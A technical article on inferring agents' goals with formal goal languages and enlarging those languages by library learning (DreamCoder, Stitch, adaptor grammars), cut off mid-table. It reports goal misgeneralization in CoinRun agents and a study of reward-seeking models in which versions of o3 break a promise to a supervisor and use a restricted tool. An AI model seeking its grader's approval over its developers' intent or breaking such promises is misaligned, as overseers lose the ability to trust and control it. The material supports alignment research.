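# Library learning and grammar growth for extending the languages in which goals are inferred

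## Goal languages and the goals they cannot state

Goal inference is working out what an agent is pursuing from a record of what it does. Its best-known form in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes behavior and returns a reward function, which gives each step a number for how much the agent values it. Researchers who want a result they can read may instead write candidate goals as short programs in a formal language, called a goal language, and ask which programs best account for the behavior. The method matters to people who train AI systems because a system can behave well throughout training while pursuing something its developers never intended.

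The designers of a goal language usually choose its vocabulary before they know what the agent is pursuing. Library learning and grammar growth enlarge that vocabulary automatically by extracting new symbols from existing programs or from data. A new symbol might make it possible to write down a goal for which the original language, or base language, had no program. It might instead leave the set of expressible goals unchanged but make some of them easier to find, or only give a shorter name to a goal that the designers favored from the start.

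### From behavior to a ranking of goals

A policy gives a probability to each action available to an agent in each state of the environment. Running the policy produces a trajectory, which is the full sequence of states and actions. Usually, the agent receives a reward at each step, and the value of a trajectory is the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted. A goal program is more general because it takes the whole trajectory as input and returns a score. For example, a simple goal program returns 1 if the agent ever touches a coin and 0 otherwise.

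Bayes' rule turns observed behavior into a ranking of such programs. For a goal program g and a trajectory τ,

P(g | τ) ∝ P(τ | g) × P(g).

The prior P(g) is the probability of goal g before anyone has watched the agent, and the likelihood P(τ | g) is the probability that an agent with goal g would produce trajectory τ. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) contains a complete small example. It describes its environments in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. Its likelihood comes from a planner, and an action is more probable when the remaining plan to the goal has a lower cost. Its prior is proportional to 1/C(g), where C(g) is the cost of the shortest plan that reaches g, so nearby goals are more probable. The list of goals is finite, so the engine can compute a probability for each one and normalize.

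Another common likelihood makes P(τ | g) proportional to exp(β·g(τ)), where g(τ) is the score of trajectory τ under goal g and β measures how reliably the agent acts on its goal. Suppose scores are 0 or 1, β is large, and a fraction q of all possible trajectories satisfy g. An agent with goal g then almost always follows one of these trajectories, so each of them is about 1/q times as probable as it would be for an agent acting at random. Each success therefore provides a factor of 16, or 4 bits, of evidence for a goal that one in sixteen trajectories satisfies, but almost no evidence for a goal that nearly all trajectories satisfy.

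The support of a prior is the set of goals to which it gives more than zero probability. Under Bayes' rule, a goal outside the support stays at zero probability whatever the agent does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explicitly assume that the true reward function belongs to the set from which the algorithm chooses. They study errors in the model of how goals turn into actions, and find that very mild errors in this model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In practice, it is hard to tell a missing goal from an error in this model. When every program fits the behavior poorly, the language may lack the right goal, or the agent may be pursuing a goal the language can express in a way that the likelihood did not account for.

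### A grammar as a prior

Researchers can set the prior by hand for a dozen goals, but not for a language whose symbols combine without limit. The usual solution is a probabilistic grammar, which lists the ways to build a program and gives each choice a probability. A program's probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices used to build it.

Take a small language, V1, for a video game with coins, enemies and keys. It has eight symbols: `and`, `eventually`, `always`, `not`, `touch`, `coin`, `enemy` and `key`. The simplest grammar gives each symbol probability 1/8 at every place in a program. The goal of touching the coin at some point is `eventually touch coin`, with prior probability (1/8)³, or 1 in 512. The goal of getting the coin without ever touching an enemy is `and eventually touch coin always not touch enemy`. That takes eight symbols, and its prior probability is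 about 1 in 17 million. (Some strings of symbols, such as `touch and coin`, make no sense. Excluding them scales up all the other probabilities by the same factor and does not change the ranking.)

The description length of a program is the number of bits needed to write it, and it equals −log₂ P(g). In V1 each symbol takes 3 bits, so the two goals have lengths of 9 and 24 bits. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* explains that an object of probability p should get a code of log₂(1/p) bits. The minimum description length principle, which favors the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data, therefore picks the same hypothesis as Bayes' rule. The designers' choice of symbols also favors some goals over others, because goals that are shorter to write in those symbols start with a higher probability, before any evidence comes in.

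### An agent that runs past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example of a trained agent with an unintended goal. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game in which the player starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still played skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

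Other researchers have found the same behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports both a replication and a remedy. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline that just moved and jumped rightward at random.

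Suppose a researcher tries to infer this agent's goal in V1. The program `eventually touch coin` fits perfectly on the training levels, but it scores 0 on levels where the agent runs past the coin, and V1 has no suitable replacement. The score a V1 program gives a trajectory depends only on its touch record, meaning which of the three kinds of object the agent touches at each moment. An agent that runs to the right wall without touching any of them and an agent that stands still at the start both leave empty records, so every V1 program gives them the same score. The goal "reach the right wall" gives them different scores, so no V1 program of any length can express it.

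The calculation still returns an answer. After enough runs in which the agent goes past the coin, probability moves to programs that the runs do satisfy, such as `always not touch enemy`, and the researcher might conclude that the agent is above all cautious. The normalized ranking would not reveal the mistake, so the researcher would have to check how well the top-ranked program predicts the behavior in absolute terms.

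A second language, V2, adds the means to describe the screen directly. It has V1's eight symbols and also `cell`, which looks up what fills a given column and row, the quantifier `exists`, the comparisons `=` and `>`, four variables, and the integers from 0 to 15. That makes 32 symbols, at 5 bits each. If the code for the agent is 2 and the code for an empty cell is 0, this program expresses "reach the right wall":

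```
(eventually
  (exists x (exists y
    (and (= (cell x y) 2)
         (not (exists u (exists v
           (and (> u x) (= (cell u v) 0)))))))))
```

In words: at some moment the agent stands in a column with no empty cell anywhere to the right of it.

| Goal | Length in V1 | Length in V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Touch the coin | 3 symbols, 9 bits | 3 symbols, 15 bits |
| Touch the coin and never an enemy | 8 symbols, 24 bits | 8 symbols, 40 bits |
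| Reach the right wall | no program | 25 symbols, 125 bits |

V2 can state the goal, but its prior puts the goal 110 bits behind "touch the coin", or odds of about 10³³ to 1 against. The training levels don't narrow this gap, because the agent satisfies both goals every time in them. The gap shrinks with each run in which the agent goes past a misplaced coin. If each such run counts 5 bits against "touch the coin", and the two goals are about equally hard to achieve by accident, 22 runs make the two goals equally probable.

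The main obstacle is therefore finding the program, not the prior. A person or a search procedure has to find it before any evidence can count for it, and V2 has about 4 × 10³⁷ strings of 25 symbols. The goal is expressible in V2 but not reachable, meaning that a search with a realistic budget, such as one that tries the shortest programs first, will not find it. Learned abstractions, which are new symbols that stand for pieces of existing code, can shorten a program like this one. V1 has no such code to abbreviate and would need an invented predicate, a new true-or-false test of what is on the screen.

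"Reach the right wall" is only one reading of the behavior. Another is that the agent simply moves right. Both readings predict the same behavior in ordinary levels, where the end wall is solid, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent carried on through the wall in all 114 cases, which favors "move right". But the critic, the part of the training setup that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall.

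Their other experiments illustrate how a language's atoms, the symbols not defined in terms of other symbols, such as V1's `touch`, limit the goals it can state. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A designer who had supplied only a single atom for "yellow line" could not have written "yellow thing". Another agent, rewarded for opening chests, collected many more keys than it could use. V1 happens to have a symbol for keys, so it can at least state the goal of touching one.

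Langosco and colleagues define the agent's apparent goal using Bayes' rule as above, but they do the calculation only in a small grid where each possible goal is one square to reach. They say the definition is of limited practical use because the computation soon becomes intractable and it is generally hard to define a useful prior over objectives.

### A goal language built from people's games

The most developed attempt at such a prior concerns human goals. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people online to explore a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and invent a single-player game to play there, with a scoring system. They collected 98 games in plain English and translated each by hand into a formal language. Every program in this language has sections on gameplay and scoring, and may also include instructions for setting up the room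 and conditions for ending the game. An interpreter runs a program on a recorded trajectory and computes the score, so these are goal programs in the full sense.

The researchers then counted the structures that the 98 programs use, ignoring which particular objects appear in them, and found 126. The most common, which occurs 62 times, describes an object that is in motion while nobody is holding it. This is how the language expresses throwing or rolling. The five most common structures make up 47.5% of all occurrences, while 63 structures, or half, appear only once. People reuse a few structures heavily and also add some that nobody else in the sample used. A method that learns from repetition would have many examples of the common structures but no repeated examples of those 63.

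Davidson and colleagues also built a generator of new games. It relies on a fitness function that uses 89 features to score how human-like a game program is. To set the weights, they contrasted each real game with 1,024 corrupted copies, each made by deleting a random part of the game and regrowing it from the grammar. They then searched for the fittest program in each of 2,000 cells, each holding games with a similar make-up. The human games fall into only 47 of these cells. They call a generated game "matched" if it shares a cell with a human game and "unmatched" if it does not.

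A hundred raters judged the games on 5-point scales without knowing where each game came from. They did not reliably distinguish matched games from real ones on any of seven questions. Unmatched games scored lower on human-likeness, averaging 2.12 against 2.67 for matched games and 2.81 for real games, and raters also found them harder to understand and less fun to play. If anything, these results overstate the quality of the unmatched games, because the researchers had excluded the ten with the lowest fitness.

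Higher fitness was associated with higher ratings for understandability, fun and human-likeness, but lower ratings for creativity (regression coefficient −0.486). Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that the fitness function scores the most typical games highest. That is plausible because the feature with the largest weight measures how closely a program's sequence of symbols resembles those in the human collection. This is a minor flaw in a generator of pleasant games, but it would be more serious in a prior for goal inference, which would assign lower probability to the unusual goals that a researcher might most want to find. The grammar alone cannot replace the fitness function, because programs sampled from it, with rule probabilities fitted to the human games, filled few of the cells and had low fitness.

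Davidson and colleagues expanded the vocabulary by hand. They began by translating the games directly into PDDL, and when they found elements of play with no clear counterpart, they added new ones, alternating between translating more games and revising the grammar. Library learning and predicate invention aim to automate this work. However, Davidson and colleagues could use the descriptions of the games to see what was missing, and someone observing a trained agent has no such descriptions.

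The researchers also excluded six games that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex to model: one referred to the game's own interface and controls, and the other described several games or levels at once. They say they excluded participants whose games needed too much subjective interpretation. The translations of the remaining 98 games fit participants' play reasonably well. Of 249 program components, 226 matched something that at least one participant did in the room, and 56 of the 98 participants satisfied every part of their own program. But this check covers only games that had already been translated into the language. The researchers doubt that a goal such as doing well in school has an obvious program.

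Handmade vocabularies are common in this line of work. *Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis* (Byers, Zhao and Niv) uses a handcrafted grammar as a prior over the goals people set themselves. Davidson and colleagues suggest using their programs as a prior for inferring goals from behavior. *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to goals people created in a physics game.

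### Goals that nobody put on the list

With CoinRun, anyone who watches the agent for a minute can guess what the language is missing. Recent language models are a harder case. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that may be reward-seeking, meaning that they have learned to pursue the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically.

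To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain behavior and the developer prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then measured how much more often the behavior appears in the first copy than in the second. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's. To check the method, they applied it to models they had trained to please the user, the grader or the developer. It identified the right party each time in a set of short Python tasks.

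They then tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

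A goal language for coding agents might have only task outcomes as its atoms: the tests pass, the task is complete, the agent keeps its promise. Inference in that language would assign "complete the task" to one copy of the late model and "keep the promise" to the other. Each program would fit reasonably well, so a researcher would infer two goals, even though a single one, "do what the grader rewards", accounts for both copies. Stating that goal requires an atom for what the model believes about its grader, which no combination of task outcomes can express.

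Højmark and colleagues could run their experiment because they already suspected the grader. They note that the experiment works only if the model's concept of a grader matches the one in the documents. They think this is likely for graders, users and developers, because it is useful for any capable model to represent them. The assumption is less safe for goals involving things people have no ready word for.

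The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford has studied the general problem, which he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on one theory when their evidence equally supported a quite different one that nobody had yet thought of. One of his examples is the step from Newton's mechanics to its successors, and he infers that today's theories probably have unconceived rivals too.

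An unconceived goal, by analogy, is one that an agent may have but that is not among the hypotheses researchers can state or have considered. Philip Kitcher replies to this kind of worry that a rival hypothesis deserves attention once somebody produces it. For trained agents, somebody often can produce one. For example, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible, and that anyone who looks only for AIs that care about reward in particular will miss them.

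## How abstractions are learned by compressing programs

Compression-based library learning searches a corpus of existing programs for recurring pieces of code. It turns a recurring piece into an abstraction if doing so reduces the total number of bits needed to write the programs and the library of abstractions.

### A worked example in V1

Suppose researchers have written twenty goal programs in V1, the eight-symbol language for the game with coins, enemies and keys. The programs have 200 symbols in total, which take 600 bits at 3 bits each. One pattern occurs twelve times:

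```
and eventually touch X always not touch enemy
```

It states the goal of touching X at some point without ever touching an enemy, where X is sometimes the coin and sometimes the key. Apart from X, it has seven symbols.

The researchers could name this pattern `safely`, so that `safely coin` means "touch the coin and never touch an enemy". Each use replaces eight symbols with two, so twelve uses remove 72 symbols and leave 128. The language now has nine symbols, so each one takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits, and the programs take about 406 bits. The definition of `safely` takes about 24 more bits, so the total falls from 600 bits to about 430.

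The definition has to count toward the total, because otherwise the best library would contain a name for each of the twenty programs. Adding the new name also makes the 104 symbols outside the pattern take 18 more bits altogether. Because both the definition and the longer encoding add bits, `safely` shortens the total only if the pattern occurs at least four times.

Adding `safely` also changes the prior over goals:

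| Goal | Length in V1 | Length with `safely` |
|---|---|---|
| Touch the coin | 9 bits | 9.5 bits |
| Touch the coin and never an enemy | 24 bits | 6.3 bits |
| Reach the right wall | no program | no program |

The original prior favored "touch the coin" over the more careful goal by about 33,000 to 1, while the new one favors the careful goal by 9 to 1. "Reach the right wall" still has no program, since `safely` only abbreviates code that V1 already allowed.

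This calculation ignores types and assumes all symbols are equally probable. A typed grammar would allow only the three objects after `touch`. It would need about 17 bits for the eight-symbol program, leaving fewer bits for an abstraction to save. A grammar fitted to the corpus would also give shorter codes to common symbols.

### The three phases of DreamCoder

People supplied the programs in this example, but DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021), the best-known library learning system, has to find programs before it can compress them. It starts with a base language and a set of tasks, typically 100 to 200. Each task gives a few examples of what a program should do, such as turning the list [1 2 3] into [2 4 6]. DreamCoder then repeats a cycle of three phases.

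The wake phase searches for a program p that solves each task x. It prefers programs with a high value of

P(p | x, L) ∝ P(x | p) × P(p | L),

where L is the current library. This is Bayes' rule as it applies to goals, with a task in place of the trajectory and a program in place of the goal. For list tasks, P(x | p) is 1 if the program gives the right output for every example and 0 otherwise. The prior P(p | L) is higher for programs that are short when written with the library. A neural network takes the examples as input and predicts which symbols a solution is likely to contain. The search tries programs in the order of probability that the network assigns them, until time runs out, and keeps up to five solutions per task.

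The abstraction phase holds these solutions fixed and looks for a better library. In the simplified form that appears in Ellis, Wong and colleagues' 2020 preprint of *DreamCoder*, it maximizes

P(L) × ∏ₓ max P(x | p′) × P(p′ | L).

The product runs over the tasks, and the maximum runs over the refactorings p′ of each solution, which are rewritten versions that compute the same thing. The library prior P(L) falls exponentially with the total size of the library's definitions. Taking −log₂ of the whole expression gives the length in bits of the library plus the best refactoring of each solution. This length fell from 600 to 430 in the V1 example, where the pattern was visible without any refactoring. DreamCoder repeatedly adds the abstraction that improves the score most, until no candidate improves it. It also refits the probability of each symbol to the programs, so it does not need V1's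 assumption that all symbols are equally probable.

The dreaming phase trains the neural network. The original tasks are too few for this, so DreamCoder generates half of the training examples itself. It samples random programs from the current library, runs them on inputs from the original tasks, and treats the results as new tasks. It then searches for the most probable solution to each new task and trains the network to predict that solution. The other half are tasks that the system solved in the wake phase.

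Because the network learns one preferred solution per task, it also learns to avoid equivalent versions of the same program. Ellis and colleagues tested this with programs that add zeros and ones. The trained network grouped repeated additions in the same way in 97.9% of cases, while three simpler setups did so in at most 63%.

Ellis and colleagues observe that the difficulty of a search is roughly its breadth, the number of likely choices at each point, raised to the power of its depth, the length of the program. A library reduces the depth but adds to the breadth, and the network brings the breadth back down. V1 has about 17 million strings of eight symbols. Once the language has `safely`, the goal of getting the coin without touching an enemy is one of 81 strings of two symbols.

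With the learned library, DreamCoder's program for sorting a list needs five function calls, and the search finds it in under ten minutes. The base language can express the same program, but it takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

### How refactoring exposes `map`

The twelve copies of the V1 pattern were identical except for X. Programs that do similar things often look less alike than that. Ellis and colleagues illustrate the problem with two list programs, one that doubles every element and one that subtracts 1 from every element. In a more readable notation than theirs:

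```
double(list)    = if empty(list) then []
                  else join(head(list) + head(list), double(tail(list)))

decrement(list) = if empty(list) then []
                  else join(head(list) - 1, decrement(tail(list)))
```

The programs differ only in the expressions `head(list) + head(list)` and `head(list) - 1`. But a new function cannot take these expressions directly as its argument, because both refer to `list`, a variable that exists only inside the programs.

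DreamCoder solves this by running evaluation backward. To evaluate a function call, a computer replaces it with the body of the function and fills in the argument. For example, applying the function "z + z" to 5 gives 5 + 5. Going backward, 5 + 5 could have come from "z + z" applied to 5, but also from "z + 5" or "5 + z". In the same way, `head(list) + head(list)` becomes "z + z" applied to `head(list)`, and `head(list) - 1` becomes "z − 1" applied to `head(list)`. The two small functions no longer mention `list`, so a program can pass them in from outside as an argument, f. The remaining code is the same in both programs:

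```
map(f, list) = if empty(list) then []
               else join(f(head(list)), map(f, tail(list)))
```

This is `map`, a basic functional programming tool that applies a function to every element of a list. Each original program shrinks to a call to `map` with its own small function, and later searches can now solve many harder tasks.

The main difficulty is the number of ways to rewrite a program. DreamCoder limits the number of backward steps, usually to three, but each of these two short programs still has about 10¹⁴ refactorings, which would take centuries to list one by one. DreamCoder instead stores them in a graph that records shared parts only once. A graph with a million nodes, computed in minutes, can represent all 10¹⁴. The earlier Exploration-Compression algorithm, which Eyal Dechter and colleagues published in 2013, also alternates between searching for programs and compressing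 them, but it does not refactor them.

### Stitch

Refactoring takes a lot of computation as programs get longer. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) avoids it with Stitch, a tool that builds each abstraction from the top down and checks it against the corpus at every step.

Stitch starts with a single hole, written `??`, that could stand for any code. At each step it fills a hole, either with a symbol, which may bring new holes with it, or with a variable such as X. In V1, the path to `safely` begins and ends like this:

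```
??
and ?? ??
and (eventually ??) ??
...
and (eventually (touch X)) (always (not (touch enemy)))
```

A partial abstraction is a pattern that still has holes. Stitch records every place in the corpus that each partial abstraction matches. Filling a hole makes the pattern more specific, so the list of matches can only stay the same or get shorter.

The score of a finished abstraction A is the amount of code that it saves:

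score(A) = size(corpus) − size(corpus rewritten with A) − size(A).

If every symbol has size 1 and X counts as part of the definition, `safely` scores 200 − 128 − 8 = 64. A pattern scores high only if it is large and matches in many places.

For a partial abstraction, Stitch calculates an upper bound on the score of any finished abstraction that could grow from it. An abstraction can save at most the whole piece of code at each place it matches, so the bound is the total size of the matching code. Suppose Stitch has already found `safely`, which scores 64, and next evaluates `always ??`. If `always` occurs 15 times in the corpus, each time at the start of a four-symbol phrase such as `always not touch enemy`, the bound is 60. Since this is below 64, Stitch can discard every abstraction that begins with `always` without evaluating them individually.

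Another rule discards any pattern with a variable that takes the same value everywhere, since writing that value into the definition saves more. This is why `safely` has a variable for the object to touch but a fixed symbol for the enemy, which all twelve programs avoid. As a result, `safely` doesn't help state the goal of getting the coin without touching a key.

The pruning removes only branches that cannot contain the best abstraction, apart from a rare exception that never changed the result in Bowers and colleagues' preliminary tests. Stitch then rewrites the corpus with the new abstraction and searches again, so later abstractions can build on earlier ones. The guarantee of finding the best abstraction applies to each one separately, not to the library as a whole.

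Bowers and colleagues ran Stitch on programs from DreamCoder's own experiments. Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder and used less than a hundredth of the memory, even though it ran on one processor and DreamCoder ran on eight. Stitch's libraries usually compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder's, with some exceptions in list processing.

Stitch was also tested on eight larger collections, each with 250 programs that draw objects or build towers. It learned up to ten abstractions from 80% of each collection. These made the remaining programs between 2.55 and 11.57 times smaller, nearly the same reduction as for the programs it had learned from. DreamCoder found no abstractions in these collections in several hours with 256 GB of memory. Stitch also failed on all eight when run without its pruning rules.

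Stitch is fast because it compares code symbol by symbol, but this also means it does not recognize that 2 × 7 and 7 × 2 are equal. To address this, *babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) also takes a list of equations, such as x + y = y + x, and searches all the equivalent versions of the programs for shared patterns. Stitch also has trouble with abstractions like `map` that take other functions as arguments. For these, Bowers and colleagues applied Stitch's search after a single step of DreamCoder's refactoring and ranked the results with DreamCoder's scoring. This recovered five standard list functions in 51 minutes, while DreamCoder alone needed four steps of refactoring and more than two and a half days.

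### What DreamCoder's results depended on

DreamCoder's experiments from 2020 and 2021 are still the main evidence that a system can build a useful library from its own solutions, but the library was not the only cause of DreamCoder's success.

In text editing, the task is to infer a rule from examples, such as one that turns "Alan Turing" into "A.T.". Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 problems from a 2017 programming competition, with ten minutes for each. After training on 128 automatically generated problems, it solved 79.6%, and the average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. The best program in the competition had solved 82.4% with more computing time, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% when given the same time. DreamCoder used a single learned library for all the problems, whereas the competition supplied a different handmade library for each.

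Part of this gain came from the neural network, which was learning at the same time. The base language was also fairly rich, since it already included `map`, `fold` (which combines the elements of a list into one result), characters and strings.

To separate these contributions, Ellis and colleagues removed either the library learning or the neural network and compared the results in six domains. The full system always solved at least as many new problems as the best alternative. The difference was clearest in drawing pictures and building block towers, where the full system solved nearly all the problems and neither reduced version solved more than 60%. They also compared DreamCoder with EC2, their earlier system, which also uses a neural network but extracts abstractions in a simpler way. DreamCoder's refactoring helped most in list processing and modestly in drawing and tower building.

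The physics experiment used 60 laws and mathematical identities from formula sheets for two American exams. DreamCoder received numerical data that obeyed each equation and started with arithmetic and a few list functions such as `map` and `fold`. It first learned the basic operations on vectors, then a general form for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. After eight cycles, it had solved 93% of the problems.

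That figure comes from the best of five runs, and the average was 84.3%. EC2 averaged 81.1%, so most of the success did not depend on the new refactoring method. The researchers also made the problem easier by expressing physical constants in Planck units, which set many of them to 1. More importantly, each dataset already contained the right quantities, so DreamCoder had to find how force depends on mass and distance without first discovering that these were the things to measure.

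Refactoring mattered much more in an experiment with a minimal language. Ellis and colleagues supplied only some basic operations from the 1959 version of Lisp and a general recursion operator, and set 20 introductory programming exercises. DreamCoder solved all 20 in about five days on 64 processors, without using its neural network. It first reinvented `fold`, then `unfold`, which builds a list from a starting value, and used these two to define its other recursive functions, including `map`. EC2 learned 14 functions to DreamCoder's 11, but they were less general, and it could not solve the harder exercises that combine two lists. Still, the recursion operator made every recursive function expressible from the start, and the exercises' solutions have a lot in common.

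The choice of tasks matters in all of these experiments. Ellis and colleagues advise that some tasks should be easy enough to solve in the base language, and that the hard ones should need the same abstractions as the easy ones. In their counterexample, nothing learned from easy list problems would help with hard graph problems. Zenkner, Dierkes and colleagues (2024), in *AbstractBeam*, object that abstractions are easy to find in DreamCoder's test domains because these contain groups of tasks that differ in a single number, such as adding 1 or adding 2 to a list.

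Zenkner and colleagues found a benefit that the objection does not explain. They added Stitch to another program synthesizer and tested it on list problems that nobody had designed with library learning in mind. The version with a library solved significantly more problems and was faster.

A similar doubt applies to Stitch's results on drawings. The drawing programs were deliberately designed with a layered structure. Cao and colleagues noticed that some of them contain operations that do nothing, such as scaling a shape by a factor of 1. They suspect that a script generated the programs from abstractions that people had designed, such as "scaled polygon". If so, the high compression comes partly from recovering those abstractions.

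The same conditions would apply to a goal language. The corpus would need some goals that are easy to find without a library, and harder goals made of the same parts. An agent's unusual goal may not share parts with anything in the corpus.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems mostly keep the compression objective, but researchers have questioned which programs a library should compress. DreamCoder and Stitch compress programs they already have. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do the same. Sixty participants built a series of black-and-white patterns from a few shapes and operations, and could save any intermediate result as a "helper" to reuse later.

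Half of the participants saw a series in which each pattern extended an earlier one, so compressing past solutions worked well. The other half saw groups of four patterns that shared a hidden component, so it helped to anticipate later patterns. The participants' helpers reflected this hidden structure in a way that models based on past solutions could not reproduce. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose abstractions to compress future tasks, but they do not settle how a system should predict those tasks. They also prove that finding the single best helper is NP-complete even in a simple setting, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

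Their distinction matters for goal inference because researchers would build a library from known goals and then use it to infer the unknown goals of other agents. `safely` saves 170 bits on twenty existing programs, but this is a reason to expect more goals that use it only if the new agents resemble the old ones.

A second problem is that a task may have many solutions, and the one the search finds may share little with the solutions to other tasks. Refactoring helps only if the solutions already share structure in some form. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) therefore combines search and refactoring by looking for a library in which every task has some solution, without first committing to particular solutions. It proves that, for certain classes of languages, an algorithm can decide whether such a library exists.

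Good compression also does not guarantee that an abstraction makes sense. *SkillComposer* (2026) uses Stitch to learn reusable skills from robot programs. Many of the highest-ranking abstractions did not correspond to anything a robot could execute, so the system selects the best valid candidate in each round and stops after ten rounds.

Language models make it possible to apply the same objective to ordinary software. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes eight ways to rewrite a group of Python programs around a shared library. The method discards any version that passes fewer tests than the original and keeps the one with the shortest description length, as measured by a second language model. On collections of competition problems, this reduced the description length by 47%, although 38% of the library functions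 were used only once. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents solve more problems with less experience when they learn abstractions for planning.

Other researchers have applied library learning beyond programs. *Twitch* (2026) runs Stitch on mathematical proofs to find abstractions for an automated theorem prover, and *Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (2026) adapts babble's algorithm to chord progressions. *VeriBase* (2026) builds libraries that contain both code and the theorems needed to verify it.

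DreamCoder's library influences which programs the next search finds, and those programs determine the next library. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that this cycle has not been proven to settle on a good library or to avoid collapsing into a narrow one. The paper's own algorithm keeps an archive of libraries that lead to different behavior, and it accepts a new abstraction only if the abstraction shortens the programs and fills a gap in the archive. This protects variety among the abstractions, but each is still a combination of existing parts within a fixed type system.

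## Nonparametric grammars and what they leave unbounded

DreamCoder and Stitch each settle on a single library. Other methods treat the library as unknown, place a prior on it, and infer it together with the programs. Statisticians call such models nonparametric because the number of parameters is not set in advance and can grow with the data. A goal language built this way has no fixed size, but whether it can add a symbol for a goal that its designers left out depends on where new symbols come from.

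### Why a fixed grammar cannot store a fragment

A probabilistic context-free grammar, the standard kind, fills in each part of a program independently of the others. Fitting its probabilities to a corpus therefore captures how common each symbol is, but not which symbols go together. Suppose a corpus contains only two fragments, `eventually touch coin` and `always not touch enemy`, in equal numbers. In the fitted grammar, `eventually` and `always` each have probability 1/2, `not` appears half the time, and `coin` and `enemy` each have probability 1/2. The grammar gives probability 1/8 to each of the two fragments, but also to each of six others that never occurred, such as `always not touch coin`.

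The obvious remedy is to add rules that produce a whole fragment in one step. Allamanis and Sutton (2014), in *Mining Idioms from Source Code*, use such rules to find idioms in Java, which they define as pieces of syntax that recur across projects and serve a single purpose. They explain that choosing the rules by maximum likelihood, so that the corpus is as probable as possible, usually leads to one rule for each complete program in the corpus. With twenty different V1 programs, each would get probability 1/20 and the whole corpus would take 86 bits instead of 600, but every other goal would have probability zero. DreamCoder avoids this problem by counting the definitions in its library toward the total length.

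Searching for the most frequent fragments has the opposite problem. Removing a symbol from a fragment can never make it rarer, so this search tends to return small, generic pieces. In Allamanis and Sutton's example, an Android idiom reads from a database and then closes the connection to the results. A frequency search would typically find the surrounding `try`, `if` and `finally`, but miss the crucial call to `close`.

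Their own system, Haggis, starts with a prior P₀ over fragments, which is lower for larger fragments and for those made of rarer rules. The probability of a fragment f then depends on both this prior and the corpus:

P(f) = (count(f) + α·P₀(f)) / (N + α),

where N is the number of fragments in the corpus that begin with the same kind of symbol, and α sets the weight of the prior. Haggis cuts every program into fragments and then repeatedly reconsiders each cut. It tends to join two neighboring fragments if they occur together often relative to how often they occur apart. On new Java files, the resulting idioms matched 23.5% of the code, compared with 4.1% for Deckard, a tool for detecting copied code.

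Allamanis and Sutton make P₀ positive for every possible fragment, so the prior excludes no idiom. They can do this because the grammar of Java is known and covers every program in their corpus. Researchers who study an agent cannot be sure that their grammar covers the agent's goal.

### The Pitman-Yor process

The formula in Haggis comes from the Dirichlet process, a special case of the Pitman-Yor process. *Adaptor Grammars* (Johnson, Griffiths and Goldwater, 2006) uses the more general process to decide whether a grammar should reuse a stored fragment or build a new one.

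The process has two settings, a discount a between 0 and 1 and a concentration b of at least 0. Suppose that there have been n draws so far, that they produced m different fragments, and that fragment k came up nₖ times. The next draw follows these probabilities:

```
reuse stored fragment k:             (n_k - a) / (n + b)
draw afresh from the base grammar:   (b + a*m) / (n + b)
```

A fresh draw can produce a fragment that is already stored. This is rare except for the shortest fragments, and the example below omits this case.

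This example uses V1 as the base grammar, with a = 0.5 and b = 1. The first draw has to be fresh, and we suppose it gives `always not touch enemy`, which has probability 1/4,096 in V1. The table shows one possible run, where E stands for this fragment and C for `eventually touch coin`.

| Draws so far | Next is E by reuse | Next is C by reuse | Next is a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
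| E | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| E, E | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
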